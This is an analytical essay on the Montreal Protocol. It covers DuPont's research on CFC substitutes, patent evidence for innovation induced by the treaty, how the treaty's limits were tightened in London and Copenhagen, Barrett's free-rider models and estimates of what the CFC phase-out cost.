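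DuPont reported on that search in 1979. In Parson's paraphrase, the company said that alternatives were possible in principle, but that all of them had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and would need ten years of research to become serious replacements. Most people took this to mean that the task was very hard and might fail, and Parson thinks DuPont intended them to.

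The research stopped soon afterwards. The EPA had proposed in 1980 to extend its controls beyond sprays, but the industry blocked the proposal and the Reagan administration had no interest in reviving it. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent. Parson says DuPont and the other companies ended their programmes within a year of the threat receding, and Dugoua, who follows his book, dates the end to around 1981. The companies expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

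By 1980 DuPont had taken several compounds to the second stage and had no commercial reason to take them further. HCFC-22 was the exception, because factories had long made it in bulk for other uses.

### The threat returns, 1986 to 1988

A lawsuit in the United States, as well as the ozone findings in Antarctica, renewed the pressure on companies. In 1980 the EPA had formally found that the remaining uses of CFCs endangered the ozone layer and public health. The Clean Air Act required the agency to issue rules after such a finding, but it had issued none. David Doniger and Alan Miller, lawyers at the environmental group NRDC, sued. Doniger describes the case in NRDC's *We Saved the Ozone Layer. We Can Save the Climate*. By 1986 Joseph Steed, environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, and Kevin Fay, director of the industry's lobby group, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable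 unless the industry acted first.

In the middle of that year the EPA held a workshop and asked DuPont what it knew about alternatives. According to Parson, the company repeated exactly what it had said in 1979 because it had done no further research since. This time, though, environmental advocates and EPA officials got across the point that some of these compounds would probably work as substitutes, given several more years of work and a higher price. Parson thinks this shift in message helped the negotiations a little.

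DuPont's *Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon-Ozone-Greenhouse Issues* (1986), which the head of the Freon division sent out that September, complicates his account. The company wrote that it had found compounds with the right physical properties for "some (but not all)" of the uses of CFCs. Neither the market nor the regulators had given anyone a reason to commercialise them or to redesign equipment for HCFC-22. With the right incentives, the company believed, it could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years, the time it would need for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to customers' equipment. Parson's paraphrase of the 1979 report gives ten years. Advocates may have interpreted DuPont's words at the workshop optimistically, but by September DuPont itself was giving a shorter estimate. That estimate was a good one, since the company introduced its first HFC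 refrigerants in 1991.

The same statement supported an international limit on CFC emissions. A month earlier, in August 1986, the industry's lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, had accepted something close to a freeze. Parson says that this first step was entirely a response to the scientific evidence and "not a bit about availability of alternatives". In his 2011 reply, Pielke quoted that phrase as if it were Parson's explanation of the whole treaty, but Parson had applied it only to the August announcement.

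The American delegation then called for the elimination of CFCs, which was more than the industry wanted. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, and the EPA wanted one of ten. During the negotiations and for some months afterwards, DuPont and the other American producers complained loudly that they had agreed only to a limit on growth and that the alternatives were unproven, but they were also expanding their research. DuPont had revived its programme in 1986, before the signing, and according to Falkner it spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

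DuPont's 1988 and 1989 budgets were a smaller increase over the earlier one than they appear. Spread evenly over five years, the earlier $70 million comes to $14 million a year, and American prices roughly doubled in the following decade. After inflation, DuPont spent about as much in 1988 as it had each year in the late 1970s, and about 50% more in 1989. The company was resuming a serious programme after a gap of several years.

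On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Existing models had not predicted losses that large until far in the future. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed advised the Freon division to give up CFCs. Senior managers agreed in less than a week, and DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFC production.

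Historians disagree about why DuPont made that decision. Parson calls it a panicked reaction to the science. DuPont's people also gave science as the reason, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect all week. Falkner argues that the panel's findings were inconclusive and did not require any particular policy, so DuPont could have defended the 50 per cent cut as a reasonable compromise, as most companies that used CFCs did. In his account, DuPont hoped to influence how the phase-out would run by moving first. Maxwell and Briscoe think that managers had in effect made the choice in 1986, and that the panel only brought it forward.

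DuPont did not have a finished replacement. In the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* (1988), company officials said that alternatives for the main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least five years away. HFC-134a still had to pass safety tests that would last at least that long. "There aren't any guarantees," Steed told the newspaper. A promising substitute for the solvent CFC-113 had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals partway through a two-year test. The article also reported that HFC-134a could directly replace CFCs in many products, which proved too optimistic. The big advances came from early 1988 onwards. By Parson's account there were many, each for one compound in one use.

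### Why DuPont backed limits without a finished product

According to Maxwell and Briscoe, a company would support limits on CFCs before it could replace them because the economics of the CFC business had been poor for a decade.

When American spray makers dropped CFCs in the 1970s, CFC producers were left with more factories than they needed. Prices stayed flat in real terms for more than ten years, and DuPont had to give large customers deep discounts. European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and its American rivals lost a fifth of the world market because of the American ban. CFCs had also become a minor line for DuPont, bringing in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue in 1986 and occupying 0.9 per cent of its employees, according to figures Dugoua cites.

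The substitutes promised better returns. Producers would need complex chemical processes and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which few competitors could afford, so they could sell smaller volumes at higher margins. Expectations about the price varied with the date and the source:

| Source of the estimate | Expected price or cost, compared with CFCs |
|---|---|
| DuPont's 1979 report, as Parson paraphrases it | At least 2 times |
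| Producers when they stopped research, around 1981, in Dugoua's account | 2 to 5 times |
| The EPA's team of experts in 1987 (cost of production) | 3 to 5 times |
| Maxwell and Briscoe, for CFC-11 and CFC-12 (selling price) | 5 to 10 times |

Andersen and colleagues give the price of CFCs at the time as $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. A car's air conditioner held roughly a kilogram, so even at ten times the price a substitute would have added less than $20 to the cost of a car, and it would have added less to the cost of a refrigerator. Buyers of new appliances would hardly have noticed the increase, but manufacturers feared having to scrap existing equipment early.

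The price gap therefore discouraged research on substitutes in 1980 but encouraged it in 1986. With no rules in prospect, no customer would pay several times as much for a gas that did the same job. Once a rule applied to every customer and competitor, the high price became a reason to develop substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the new market "depended on government intervention" for its creation.

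An international rule also suited DuPont better than a domestic one. The United States had already banned one use of CFCs while Europe carried on, and DuPont expected the EPA to demand a faster phase-out than a treaty would. It backed the Protocol on the understanding that European producers would gain no advantage from it. Those producers had good access to their governments. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the Americans once found an official European negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, the French producer (Benedick 2005). He thought the European companies mainly wanted to keep their market and put off the cost of switching for as long as they could.

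Commercial motives of this kind are hard to prove. Maxwell and Briscoe infer them largely from the state of the market, and DuPont officials denied that the expiry of old patents had influenced them. The company also conducted a genuine scientific review in 1986. Steed and McFarland ran models much like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization review and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. Managers could accept that conclusion and also see that the substitutes would be more profitable. If they were counting on a windfall, they misjudged part of it. Electronics companies did not wait for a new solvent, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, and in 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits on the CFCs that were left.

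### The story of a secret breakthrough

European producers suspected that DuPont changed course in 1986 because it had already solved the technical problem. Parson traces the published version of this claim to a 1993 article by James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner in *International Environmental Affairs*. They had interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival, who said that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and that the American delegation had pushed the Protocol through to give the company an advantage. Parson thinks Maxwell and Weiner repeated this uncritically.

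Maxwell's later article with Briscoe instead describes the breakthrough as something European companies feared, and describes DuPont's progress on substitutes by 1986 as only "limited". ICI's executives had reason to prefer the breakthrough story, since it attributed a defeat in the negotiations to a plot.

Parson's book also gives a practical reason to doubt it. A company can secretly develop a new way to make a compound, but it needs appliance makers and electronics factories to try the compound before it can show that it works as a refrigerant or solvent. Several producers were also working on the same few molecules, so any that delayed filing a patent risked losing it to another.

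### Counting patents

Dugoua tested the dispute statistically in a study published in final form in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, according to the London School of Economics' research archive. Dugoua examined whether the treaty caused induced innovation, meaning research and invention prompted by an actual or expected rise in the cost of the old way of doing things. If the substitutes had been ready, the treaty should have made little difference to research on them.

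She chose 14 molecules, 12 from the industry's own environmental study of CFC substitutes and two from the histories by Benedick and Parson. She then searched the text of 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for each molecule's names, which can be numerous (HCFC-22 has 39 synonyms). The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles, only a few of each from before 1987.

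A rise after 1987 could have other causes, such as a general boom in chemical research. For comparison Dugoua used hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law lists because they harm health. They appear in similar kinds of patents and have nothing to do with ozone. She left out three that companies had proposed as CFC substitutes, along with those that patents mentioned far more often than the average substitute, and kept the 28 whose trend before 1987 was closest to that of the 14 molecules. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

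effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (pollutants after − pollutants before)

Her main estimate, which also adjusts for the subject matter of the documents, is about 21 extra patents a year for each molecule between 1988 and 1992. The average before the treaty was 5.4, so this is a rise of nearly 400 per cent. For articles the rise was more than 500 per cent. The difference from the comparison group becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles. Patents on HFC-134a rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year by the end of the decade.

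That method counts a patent once for every molecule it names, and 40 per cent of the patents name more than one. So Dugoua also treated all 14 substitutes as a single subject and compared them with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. This gave a smaller but safer estimate of the gap after 1987, about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles. A 1983 study had estimated that capping CFC production would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent, so a 135 per cent rise in patents means that each 1 per cent increase in price brought 0.14 to 0.27 per cent more patents. That fits research on energy prices, which found about 0.06 per cent in the short run and 0.35 per cent in the long run.

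She then checked whether companies had kept finished inventions secret until they knew that a market was coming. If they had, they should have rushed to patent them in the months after September 1987, but monthly patent counts rose gradually, with no spike. Most of the patents DuPont and Allied received date from after 1989. Of the 566 companies that patented work on the substitutes after the treaty, 87 per cent had never done so before, and they filed 43 per cent of the patents.

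The test is good evidence against a large hidden stock of inventions but weaker evidence against a small one. Dugoua found that in the weeks after the signing, both DuPont and Allied applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, and she infers that they had a head start on some technologies. DuPont had restarted its research the year before, so it could have had a few patents ready to file in late 1987 without a secret breakthrough.

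The study may also understate research before the treaty, because Dugoua took most of the molecules from a list that the industry drew up in December 1988, after it had chosen what to pursue. The sample omits compounds that companies had already abandoned as too toxic, such as HCFC-133a. All 14 molecules are fluorocarbons, which eventually took over only about 15 per cent of the former uses of ozone-depleting substances. The study also leaves out water-based cleaners and pump sprays, which were among the earliest successful substitutes.

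Patent counts also cannot show how close a substitute was to being ready. Companies patent ways of making a compound, mixtures that contain it and new applications, but rarely the results of a two-year toxicity study or the experience gained from running a factory. Some patents, such as the most cited one, for an asthma spray, mention a molecule without helping to replace CFCs in the uses that mattered most.

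Dugoua says that the estimate also includes the effects of the ratifications, the 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that followed, not just the signing in Montreal. The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont's announcement both came in March 1988, before the effect became significant, and the comparison with air pollutants cannot separate their effects from the treaty's. Dugoua also found that patents rose about as much for six molecules with only industrial uses, which the public never saw, so a boycott is an unlikely cause. This does not show how much companies were responding to the treaty itself and how much to new evidence that stricter rules would follow.

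### Where things stood in September 1987

The evidence supports different answers for different uses of CFCs.

| Substitute and use | Stage reached | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbon propellants, pumps and sticks, for sprays | Sold at scale in the United States since the 1970s | Adoption in Europe and elsewhere |
| HCFC-22, for home air conditioning | Sold at scale | Nothing |
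| HCFC-22, in place of CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars | Known in principle | Suitable equipment |
| HFC-134a, for refrigerators and cars | Made in the laboratory | Compatible oils and seals, long-term toxicity tests, factories |
| HCFC-123 and HCFC-141b, for insulating foam and other uses of CFC-11 | Made in the laboratory | Trials in use, long-term toxicity tests, factories |
| New solvents or cleaning methods, for electronics | At most made in the laboratory | Trials on real circuit boards, changes to military specifications |

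Sunstein claims that manufacturers were already switching, which is true of American sprays but not of most other CFC use. Pielke is right that DuPont had identified the leading substitute refrigerant and knew how to make it. Parson says the crucial advances all came after the decision to cut CFCs, and this holds for refrigeration, insulating foam and solvents. Demonstrating a substitute in those uses meant reaching the third and fourth stages, and no new compound had reached them by then.

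CFC use could be cut in half without any new compound. Sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances in 1987, and garages and factories wasted a good deal of the rest. The United States had fewer easy cuts left because it had already given up most CFC sprays. Dugoua compares the problem to a cost curve that starts low and flat, then becomes steep and uncertain after the easy savings. Falkner reports that in 1987 neither the producers nor the companies that used CFCs accepted that a complete phase-out was economically or technically feasible.

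The timing of the research also suggests that the prospect of regulation largely drove it. Companies worked on substitutes while they feared regulation in the late 1970s, stopped around 1980 when the fear passed, and started again in 1986 when it returned. The molecules were the same throughout, and they were still going to cost more than CFCs. The ozone hole had meanwhile made the science more alarming, but it affected the companies' research budgets largely by making new rules more likely. Companies expected those rules before the treaty was signed, so DuPont restarted its research a year before the signing, when it had no substitute ready.

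For refrigerators and cars, the delegates in Montreal had only a forecast from the largest producer that it could supply alternatives in about five years if governments gave it a reason to. They could not know whether HFC-134a would pass its safety tests, which had not yet begun in earnest.

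## How did a 50 per cent cut become a full phase-out?

The delegates in Montreal could not know how quickly companies would replace CFCs, so they wrote a treaty that later meetings could tighten. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the date forward to the start of 1996. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted this tightening procedure among the Montreal Protocol's main innovations in international law.

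### How the limits work

The treaty sets each developed country's limits as percentages of its own CFC production and consumption in 1986. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes that year, exported 30 and imported 10, so its consumption was 80 tonnes. Under the 1987 schedule, from mid-1998 it could consume no more than 40 tonnes a year and produce no more than 50, plus a small allowance for supplying developing countries.

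In *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a pamphlet for the London think tank Policy Exchange, the economist Scott Barrett explains why the treaty limits both production and consumption. If it limited only production, a country could close its factories and buy CFCs from a country outside the treaty. The limit on consumption removes that option and makes it less profitable to stay outside the treaty. From 1993 a country could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when it calculated its consumption, so those exports used up its own allowance.

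The 1987 limit applied to the five CFCs together and did not specify which uses had to end, so a government could cut CFCs in sprays and packaging first and leave refrigerators until later. Recycled CFCs do not count as production, and neither do controlled chemicals used as feedstock, which a factory turns into other chemicals.

### How the parties can tighten them

The parties can change the limits in two ways. An adjustment makes the schedule stricter for a chemical that the treaty already controls. The parties try to reach consensus and can vote if they fail. In 1987 the rule required two thirds of those voting, who had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Since London, the two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against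 it, about six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

An amendment adds new chemicals or obligations and binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting produced adjustments, which took effect in March 1991, and an amendment, which took effect in August 1992, after enough countries had ratified it.

The treaty also requires the parties to review the limits at least every four years, after expert panels have reported. The first panels reported in 1989 on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. The parties later merged the last two into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose committees examine each use of the chemicals and report which uses could now switch to substitutes. Its members come from the industries concerned, the bodies that set their technical standards and the agencies that regulate them. Barrett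 sees two advantages in this. The companies that must carry out a new limit have already helped to judge whether it is feasible, and companies have a reason to develop alternatives if they expect a proven one to lead to a stricter limit. The disadvantage is that industry experts may favour the alternatives their own companies prefer, as Andersen and colleagues say happened with hydrocarbon refrigerators.

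A complete ban needs some way of dealing with the last difficult uses. In Copenhagen the parties agreed that a use is essential if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. Governments nominate such uses, the panel assesses them, and the parties decide how much of the chemical to allow. Asthma inhalers were the main example for CFCs. These exemptions let the parties set a phase-out date for all other uses without waiting until every use had a substitute.

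### Developing countries and the Multilateral Fund

In 1987 developing countries used few CFCs, but their demand was rising. India and China pointed out during the negotiations that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90 per cent of its CFCs, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The treaty let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a head delay compliance by ten years and increase their use up to that level in the meantime. After London, these countries also had to phase out CFCs completely, by 2010.

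A delay alone did not persuade the largest of them to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts that India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first refused to join. The London meeting therefore set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if more developing countries joined. Rich countries contribute on the same scale as for the United Nations budget. The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost of an ozone-safe method over the old one, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory's production line to a new refrigerant. By 2009 governments had contributed more than $2.5 billion. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

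The treaty also limits trade in controlled substances, and in products containing them, with countries that have not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They later stopped importing products that contained CFCs from them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Non-members were exempt if they could show that they kept to the treaty's limits.

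### What changed in London and Copenhagen

| Meeting | CFCs in developed countries | Other chemicals in developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20 per cent cut in 1993, 50 per cent in 1998 | Halons: freeze in 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent cut in 1995, 85 per cent in 1997, phase-out in 2000 | Halons and carbon tetrachloride: phase-out in 2000. Methyl chloroform, a degreasing solvent: phase-out in 2005 |
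| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent cut in 1994, phase-out in 1996 | Halons: phase-out in 1994. Carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform: phase-out in 1996. HCFCs: cap in 1996, phase-out by 2030. Methyl bromide, a pesticide: freeze in 1995 |

The 50 per cent cut agreed in Montreal was a compromise between an American proposal to cut by 95 per cent and a European offer to freeze. By the summer of 1989 the parties' options included a complete phase-out of CFCs. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which combined the findings of the first expert panels, compared several versions of a phase-out with the existing treaty. Another UNEP paper from the same negotiations reported that the technical panel had found ways to end the production and use of CFCs within 10 to 15 years, but that nobody could yet estimate the cost of many of them in detail.

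These options depended heavily on HCFCs. The synthesis report assumed that HCFCs with an average ozone depletion potential of 0.05 would replace half of the CFCs. Since the main CFCs have a potential of 1 on the treaty's list, the replacements would do about 2.5 per cent (half of 0.05) as much damage as the CFCs had done. The draft could therefore present the problem as nearly solved before anyone had a chlorine-free chemical for every use.

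Several substitutes had advanced by the time delegates met in London. Electronics companies had water-based cleaners and were developing no-clean soldering, makers of foam packaging had switched to HCFC-22, and garages had machines for recovering refrigerant. In 1988 the trade press expected no commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later, according to Falkner, DuPont said it would begin by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of ICI. ICI had been one of the main sources of British resistance but now saw a market in the substitutes. The European Community, which had resisted deep cuts in 1987, pressed for a phase-out.

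By the Copenhagen meeting, HFC-134a was on sale, carmakers were designing it into new models and the first results of the joint toxicity tests were available. Scientists had also found that the ozone layer over the middle latitudes was thinning in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun, as well as in winter. Both developments were reasons to bring the phase-out date forward, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decision.

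Governments depended on companies to tell them what was possible. As Falkner points out, they never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes, so the companies' investment decisions did much to set the pace of the treaty. This influence was clearest with HCFCs. DuPont and the French company Atochem expanded their production of HCFCs while developing HFCs, and the industry's American lobby group warned governments against a hasty phase-out of either. ICI moved more quickly to HFCs, and most European governments came to argue for earlier limits on HCFCs. The United States, which had pushed Europe to act on CFCs, was now the more cautious of the two.

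The cap agreed in Copenhagen was generous. From 1996 a developed country's annual HCFC consumption, weighted by ozone depletion potential, could equal

its HCFC consumption in 1989 + 3.1 per cent of its CFC consumption in 1989

The treaty gives HCFC-22 an ozone depletion potential of 0.055, so the 3.1 per cent allowance let a country replace 56 per cent of its old CFC tonnage with HCFC-22 (0.031/0.055), in addition to any HCFCs it already used.

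### Barrett's argument that cooperation was cheap

There is no world government to force countries to join a treaty or stay in it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes from two mathematical models that, when many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little beyond what countries would do anyway. In the first model, as Dugoua summarises it, many countries join only when cutting pollution is cheap. But countries would then make much of the cut without a treaty, so cooperation adds little. Barrett used the Montreal Protocol as an example.

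The US EPA's estimates for the 1987 treaty support this reading. Sunstein takes them from a later book by Barrett. Monetary amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States alone makes the cuts | All parties make the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
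| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these estimates, the United States' benefits would have been about 65 times its costs if it acted alone and 170 times if every country acted. Acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. As other countries used more CFCs, the ozone layer would still have lost 49 per cent of its ozone by 2100, compared with 50 per cent without any controls. The true difference may be larger because, as GAO notes, the EPA could not estimate losses beyond 50 per cent with certainty.

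Most of the benefits came from avoiding skin cancer, which the EPA expected to cause more than five million deaths by 2165 without controls. Valuing deaths so far in the future requires a discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits, and the agency chose a fairly low one. But the benefits of acting alone were so much greater than the costs that a much higher rate could have left a large gain. More importantly for the history of the phase-out, the $21 billion was the cost of halving CFC use, so it is not evidence that ending CFC use altogether looked cheap in 1987.

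The figures probably affected the decision. President Reagan's budget office opposed strong controls and the EPA favoured them. According to Benedick, the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the dispute with a study that found the benefits far outweighed even the industry's estimate of the costs. Chance may also have mattered. Dugoua repeats the suggestion that having skin cancer removed twice influenced Reagan.

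In a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs, each country would do better by not cutting, whatever the others did, although all would be better off if all cut. Sunstein argues that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States had a reason to act whatever other countries did. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), lists the ozone layer among problems that share features of one. Both can be right about different countries and different sizes of cut. The United States would gain from halving its CFCs alone, but a poor country with other priorities might gain little from its own cuts, and a country willing to cut by half might refuse to go further unless others did.

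Evidence on what would have happened without a treaty is also mixed. Sunstein cites research by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler showing that many countries cut CFC emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required, though he concedes that these countries may have been anticipating the treaty. Swanson and Mason's *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (2002) used data from about 30 countries over 13 years and found that CFC production rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 a head, in 1986 dollars, and then fell. They projected from this that production would have tripled in fifty years without the Protocol, mostly because of growth in developing countries. The projection extends past behaviour and cannot fully allow for the alarm over the ozone hole, but it does suggest that the voluntary cuts in rich countries would not have been enough.

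### How trade measures dealt with free riders

A country that stays out of the treaty can free ride, benefiting when others protect the ozone layer while selling cheap CFCs itself. Barrett argues that trade measures solved this problem by reducing what a country gained from staying out. As more countries joined, the market for an outsider's CFCs and refrigerators shrank, and so did the number of countries willing to sell to it. Joining then became a coordination game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others have.

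A threat to stop trading is often not credible, because carrying it out also hurts the country that made it. Barrett thinks the threat was credible for ozone because of leakage. If the parties had kept trading freely with outsiders, CFC production would have moved abroad, and their own companies would have lost business without much benefit to the ozone layer. The parties therefore had their own reasons to restrict the trade. The money for developing countries made the threat look fair, because the parties could offer to cover a country's extra costs before punishing it for refusing to join.

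By Barrett's account, the parties never had to use the trade measures against a country that stayed out. The closest test came when Russia warned that it would miss its deadline and the parties implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, which Barrett says worked. Otherwise the evidence is indirect, because a threat goes unused both when it works and when it is unnecessary. China and India joined only after the parties had promised money, so we cannot tell from their decisions how much the threat of lost trade mattered.

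Trade measures also had limits. They may have broken world trade rules, which forbid governments to discriminate between trading partners, although no country had complained to the World Trade Organization when Barrett wrote. The original treaty also anticipated a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. Experts advised that this was not feasible, and the parties never adopted it. An inspector can find CFC-12 in a refrigerator but can't easily tell which solvent a factory used to clean a circuit board.

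### The reply from induced innovation

Dugoua objects that Barrett's theory usually treats the cost of cutting pollution as fixed, though she does not reject the theory itself. If a first round of cuts prompts research, the next round becomes cheaper, and a treaty can later include cuts that were too expensive at the start. On this view, the 1987 treaty was a modest first step whose main achievement was to make the London and Copenhagen agreements possible.

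In a simple example, ten equal countries share the ozone layer. Each can make one easy and one hard cut in its CFC use, and every cut is worth 1 to each country, or 10 in all. An easy cut costs the country that makes it 3. A hard cut costs it 12, but research prompted by the first round of cuts lowers this to 6.

| Cut | Cost | Gain or loss to a country cutting alone | Gain or loss to each country if all ten cut |
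|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 10 − 3 = +7 |
| Hard, before research | 12 | 1 − 12 = −11 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Hard, after research | 6 | 1 − 6 = −5 | 10 − 6 = +4 |

No country would make any of these cuts alone, but all ten would gain from a treaty covering the easy ones. If the treaty included the hard cuts at their original cost, each country would lose 2 on them, so a sensible negotiator would leave them out. After the research, each country gains 4 from the hard cuts, and the parties can add them. Someone who looked only at the first treaty might conclude that it was too weak to matter.

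The research does not remove the reason to free ride. Suppose nine countries make the easy cut and the tenth is deciding whether to join them. If it joins, it gains 10 and pays 3, for a net gain of 7. If it stays out, it gains 9 and pays nothing. It is 2 better off staying out, so trade measures must cost it more than 2 to make joining worthwhile.

Without a penalty, few countries would sign even the easy treaty. Suppose signatories make the cut only when their group gains more than it spends. Three signatories would each gain 3 and pay 3, so they would not cut. Four would each gain 4 and pay 3, and none would leave, because the other three would then stop cutting and the leaver would lose its net gain of 1. But if five signed, each would have a net gain of 2, and any one of them could leave and gain 4 while the other four kept cutting. The treaty would therefore settle at four members out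 of ten.

Adding the hard cuts makes free riding more attractive. A country that makes both cuts with everyone else gains 20 and pays 9, leaving 11. A country that makes neither while the other nine make both receives 18, so trade measures would now have to cost it more than 7 to deter free riding. Research brought the cost of a hard cut down to 6, which makes it worthwhile for the group, but a country acting alone still gains only 1 from it. This is why Barrett's point about enforcement still holds despite Dugoua's reply. Barrett notes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when there is most to gain from it, because the penalties must be larger.

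The example treats the countries as equal, but the United States valued its own cuts at far more than they cost and was ready to lead. It also assumes that the research succeeds. If research had lowered the cost of the hard cuts only to 11, there would have been no second agreement. Nor does the example explain why anyone did the research. A treaty that required only easy cuts would have given companies little reason to develop a new refrigerant, because they could have complied with pump sprays and recycling. Companies must have expected stricter limits to follow. The treaty's regular reviews made that expectation reasonable, and the patent evidence fits it, but the worsening scientific findings encouraged the same expectation.

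### What the phase-out cost

Sunstein writes that the treaty cost even less than expected because of new technology. The most careful comparison, Hammitt's *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (2000), had more mixed results. It compared American forecasts of the marginal cost of limiting CFCs, which is the cost of giving up one more kilogram, with later estimates based on the prices buyers paid. Under a cap, the market price is a guide to this cost, because users who can switch cheaply do so and the rest bid for what remains.

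Forecasts of the marginal cost of cutting CFC use published in May 1986 were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main refrigerants and blowing agents, and slightly too low for the solvent CFC-113. Forecasts published in August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low. One possible reason is that they were for a 50 per cent cut, while buyers in the early 1990s were preparing for a complete phase-out. These results do not show that regulation always costs less than people fear. They also concern the cost of eliminating the last kilogram, not the total cost, so a few users with no alternative could push the price up even if most had switched cheaply.

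Studies of other regulations are also mixed. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reviewed 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 and too low for 6. Forecasts were too high partly because of unexpected innovation, and partly because some rules reduced pollution by less than planned and so cost less. For the rules issued by two American federal agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution avoided were too low about as often as they were too high.

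Forecasts of the total cost of ending CFC use varied widely, partly because they covered different things:

| Source | What it covers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, as Sunstein reports it | The 1987 cuts, United States | $21 billion in all, 1985 dollars |
| National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) | Full phase-out, United States | About $2.0 billion a year, 1990 dollars |
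| The same study | Full phase-out, worldwide | About $6.3 billion a year, 1990 dollars |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* | Refrigeration and air conditioning, United States | $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years |
| A 1997 Canadian study, as Sunstein reports it | The treaty, worldwide, 1987 to 2060 | $235 billion |

The National Academies estimated that the phase-out would cost the United States about $20 billion over a decade. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, expected the cooling industry alone to pay at least twice as much. The National Academies assumed that HCFCs would cost twice as much as CFCs, and HFCs three times as much. It took its estimates of CFC reductions from DuPont, which had based them on its 1988 market forecasts. A forecast that includes the cost of replacing working machines early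 gives a higher total than one that counts only the chemicals.

The EPA's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* reports that owners who replaced old equipment with more efficient models were saving almost 7 billion kilowatt hours a year by 2000, worth $480 million. Some of them would have bought more efficient equipment anyway when the old machines wore out, so only part of the saving is due to the phase-out.

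### Why CFC use fell so quickly at first

Dugoua calculates from UNEP data that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the treaty. She attributes the rapid early fall to recycling, more efficient use and substitutes that were already suitable for particular uses. The dates support her, because DuPont was not due to start making HFC-134a commercially until the end of 1990, so new HFCs can explain almost none of the earlier reduction. The early reductions came from changes in sprays, foam packaging, car servicing and electronics.

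The EPA spent a total of $441,100 sponsoring nine conservation projects to recover CFCs and halons or avoid using them. That was a tiny fraction of what DuPont alone was spending on its search for new chemicals. Getting results took much more than these initial grants, because garages had to buy recovery machines and factories had to change how they worked.

From 1990 the United States taxed producers and importers of the main CFCs $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the product, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout*. Recycled CFCs were exempt. A garage that recovered a kilogram therefore saved the roughly $4.50 it would have paid for a new one, compared with $1.50 without the tax. The tax hardly affected the price of a new car or refrigerator, but it gave businesses that handled the gas in bulk a much stronger reason not to waste it.

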